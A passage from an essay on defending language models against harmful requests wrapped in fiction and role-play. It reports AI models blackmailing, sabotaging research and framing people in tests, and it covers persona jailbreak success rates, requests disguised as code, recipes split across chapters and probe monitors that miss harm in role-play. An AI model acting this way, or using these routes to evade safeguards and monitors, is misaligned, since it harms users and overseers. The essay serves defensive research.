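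It is also uncertain how HARC would handle a novelist's requests. Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with ordinary chat, which differ in subject as well as in harm, so a murder scene might activate the direction just because it mentions poison. The low refusal rate on XSTest is reassuring, but a chapter about a poisoning is a harder test than a short question containing an alarming word. HARC slightly improved the models' scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, but the main results include no separate score for fiction.

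They also don't include a success rate for the persona prompt. After HARC training, the prompt's activations moved to where those of plain harmful requests had been, which suggests that the model would refuse it but doesn't establish that. Harmful requests disguised as programming still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama and 34% in Qwen. HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, so it does little when a request produces almost none. A story that hides its purpose well enough might succeed for the same reason.

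Chua and colleagues didn't test HARC against attackers who knew about it, but they found that someone with access to the model's weights could undo it by training on about 160 harmful examples. For an open model, HARC therefore protects at best against users who only write prompts.

### Holding the model near its usual character

Another approach limits how far a role can take the model from its normal behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost. The roles varied most along a range from bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators and consultants. The models' default character, the helpful assistant, was close to the evaluators and consultants. The researchers calculated a direction for this difference by subtracting the average activation for the roles from that for the default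 character.

They then set a minimum for how strongly the activations point in this direction:

new activation = old activation − v × min(v · old activation − τ, 0)

where v is the direction, with length 1, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 5. If a role has lowered the component along v to 2, the formula adds 3 and brings it back to 5. If the component is 7, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping, although it works as a floor. It differs from ordinary steering in leaving the model alone whenever it is already behaving like the assistant.

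Persona prompts designed to obtain harmful answers succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions asked plainly. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Even at the lowest of those success rates, a 60% reduction would leave about one in four attempts successful. The researchers chose which layers to cap, and how strongly, based on results from these tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new prompts.

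Capping's main weakness for fiction is that it restricts the model's character rather than harmful content. In Gemma and Qwen, "poet" was one of the roles least like the assistant, and in Qwen, "dramatic" and "enigmatic" were among the traits at the far end of the axis. The best setting put the floor at about the assistant's average, so capping would pull a narrator with a very different voice back towards the assistant.

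The cap would probably leave most writing help unaffected, since the models stayed within the assistant's usual range in ordinary conversations about writing. But requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, were among the messages that moved them away from it. The cap is therefore most likely to interfere when a novelist wants prose that doesn't sound like a chatbot, and none of the four performance tests measures that effect.

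Distance from the assistant is also a poor guide to whether a model will give harmful answers. A model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the roles, distance correlated moderately with harmful answers to a later question (r = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation.

Still, a capped model can stay in character and withhold help. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information. With the cap, it kept the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. This was a single case, but it is the desired behavior, and a count of refusals alone would not have shown that the model stayed in character.

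The floor may also need to be set separately for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages in Qwen3 32B. If the model's normal state in some language lies below the English floor, the cap will alter even its ordinary answers. If it lies well above, a role can move the model far from that state before the cap has any effect.

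### Checking the answer from outside

HARC and capping both change the model that writes the story. A developer can instead have a second model, a classifier, read the conversation or the answer and block harmful content. This suits the problem well because a dangerous recipe still works when a fictional villain recites it, so the classifier doesn't have to identify the speaker or judge the quality of the scene.

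Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named for the written rules that determine what they allow and block. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats the safeguard on many different questions.

Testing has since become more automated. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the reward programme it ran from April to September for attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. This is good evidence of how hard the company looks for weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often a request hidden in a story gets through.

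These classifiers cover a few catastrophic subjects, but most fictional crimes are ordinary. Extending them to all crime could block far more harmless stories than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 out of a million stories contain a usable recipe, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would block 95 recipes and about 5,000 harmless stories, so 98% of the blocked stories would be harmless. The same error rates might be acceptable for biological weapons, where a single success could be disastrous. For poisoned soup, it would be better to have the model rewrite the flagged passage without the recipe than to cut the scene off.

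A classifier may also be influenced by the story. If it is a language model, the story is part of its context too, and could affect its judgement as it affects the first model's. Developers can check this by giving the classifier the same passage with and without the surrounding fiction, which shouldn't change the verdict. They should also test it on a recipe split across several chapters, since each part might look harmless alone.

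### Teaching the reasons

Training can also target the model's judgement. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied imagined settings that involve the AI itself, including one in which a company plans to replace an AI that has discovered an engineer's affair and could use it for blackmail. The researchers think earlier Claude models treated such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the behaviour expected of an AI in such a story. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The new name seems to have partly detached the model from the character its safety training had shaped.

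Researchers compared several kinds of training data by measuring how often a model misbehaved after training on each, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
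| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last kind of data is least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. It matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. To make the advice good enough, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

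Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. An imagined setting can therefore strengthen a model's good conduct as well as weaken it, at least when the model learns from it in training.

Seven months later, another team at Anthropic was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training the model on dilemmas like those in the tests generalised poorly, with hardly any improvement in its conduct in a broader audit. They present the advice data as an exception and don't fully understand why some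 of their methods work. Together, the two accounts suggest that training can carry over to unfamiliar settings, but that a developer shouldn't assume it has.

Training on the constitution may not keep safety knowledge in force during role-play. After that training, the model still answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. If a model doesn't fully identify with its own character, it may be easier to replace that character by assigning another one.

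In another experiment, the researchers added tools and more varied system prompts to training conversations that contained harmful requests. Some of these prompts described a situation in which helping would supposedly be acceptable, as many role-play prompts do. With these additions, the model's conduct in the dilemmas improved slightly faster. The researchers didn't report whether the model became better at refusing to give a recipe inside a story.

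Teaching a model why something is dangerous suits the poisoner's scene in principle. Someone who understands why a recipe is dangerous can see that it is just as dangerous in a novel, and that a cruel character is not dangerous. But none of these tests involved a user writing fiction, so they did not measure how often a model wrongly refuses such requests or how well it writes the fiction.

### What the developers' rules can settle

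Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI does this in its public Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. One reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

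Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two changes that bear on fiction. It reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, and that a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The two are fairly compatible in the poisoner's scene. Three earlier chapters of a thriller are good evidence that the user wants a frightening fourth one, but poor evidence that a recipe for the poison would be safe, because it would work for anyone who copied it, including someone who wrote the chapters to get it.

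OpenAI's earlier announcement, *sharing the latest model spec*, already struck this balance. It committed to letting people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, but set limits on facilitating harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts line by line and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

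In fiction, the extreme cases are easy. A model should write about a death in a country house but should not write out a nerve agent's synthesis as dialogue. Requests in between are harder, such as a thriller whose detective solves the case by working out how the poison was made. A useful example would show how much the detective can explain without giving readers instructions for making the poison.

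A written rule can affect what a model learns, though it doesn't show what the model will do. The clearest evidence is the advice experiment, in which training had little effect unless the answers had been rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution. Graders can also use rules to decide what counts as a usable recipe, which the first of the three measures depends on.

### Testing a monitor inside the story

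If a remedy fails, a monitor might still catch the harmful answer. Developers often monitor a model's written reasoning, but this may become less reliable. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

Such a monitor might be a probe that raises an alarm when its score for harm passes a threshold. Developers would normally set the threshold on plain prompts. Here are invented scores for a probe with its threshold at 5:

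| Setting | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7 to 9 | 1 to 3 |
| Long role-play | 3 to 4 | −3 to −1 |

In the role-play, every harmful request still scores above every harmless one, so the probe would look perfect in a study that reported only how well it ranks them. But the monitor would miss every harmful request, because none reaches the threshold of 5. The English floors for activation capping failed in other languages for a similar reason.

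A new threshold would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if the ranking reversed, as the truth probe's did in Gemma during the conversation about chakras. A probe for harm might be more stable, since the contrast at the request mostly persisted in Chowdhury and colleagues' role-plays. But those role-plays were single prompts, while Gemma's representations changed over a conversation.

A fair test would therefore present the same requests as plain prompts, in a short story, after 20 turns of role-play, and as a character's dialogue. The developer would set the monitor's threshold using the plain prompts and keep it fixed for the other settings. For each setting, the developer would report how many harmful requests the monitor caught and how many harmless ones it flagged. The harmless requests should include violent and frightening scenes, because otherwise a probe that only detected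 the topic of poison would pass.

The monitor should also keep checking the answer as the model generates it, since harm that is hard to detect in the request may show in the answer, as it did for the reworded requests in *HARC*. Checking only the start of the answer would not be enough for fiction, because a recipe may not appear until several pages into a chapter.

Lu and colleagues suggest using a model's position on the assistant axis as another warning sign. Alone, this would produce many false alarms in fiction, since playing a ghost or a poet well is supposed to move the model away from the assistant. It might work better combined with a probe for harm, so that the alarm is raised only when the model has both left its usual character and begun to write something dangerous. Developers would have to test the combination in long stories too, because a role could shift both measurements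 at once.
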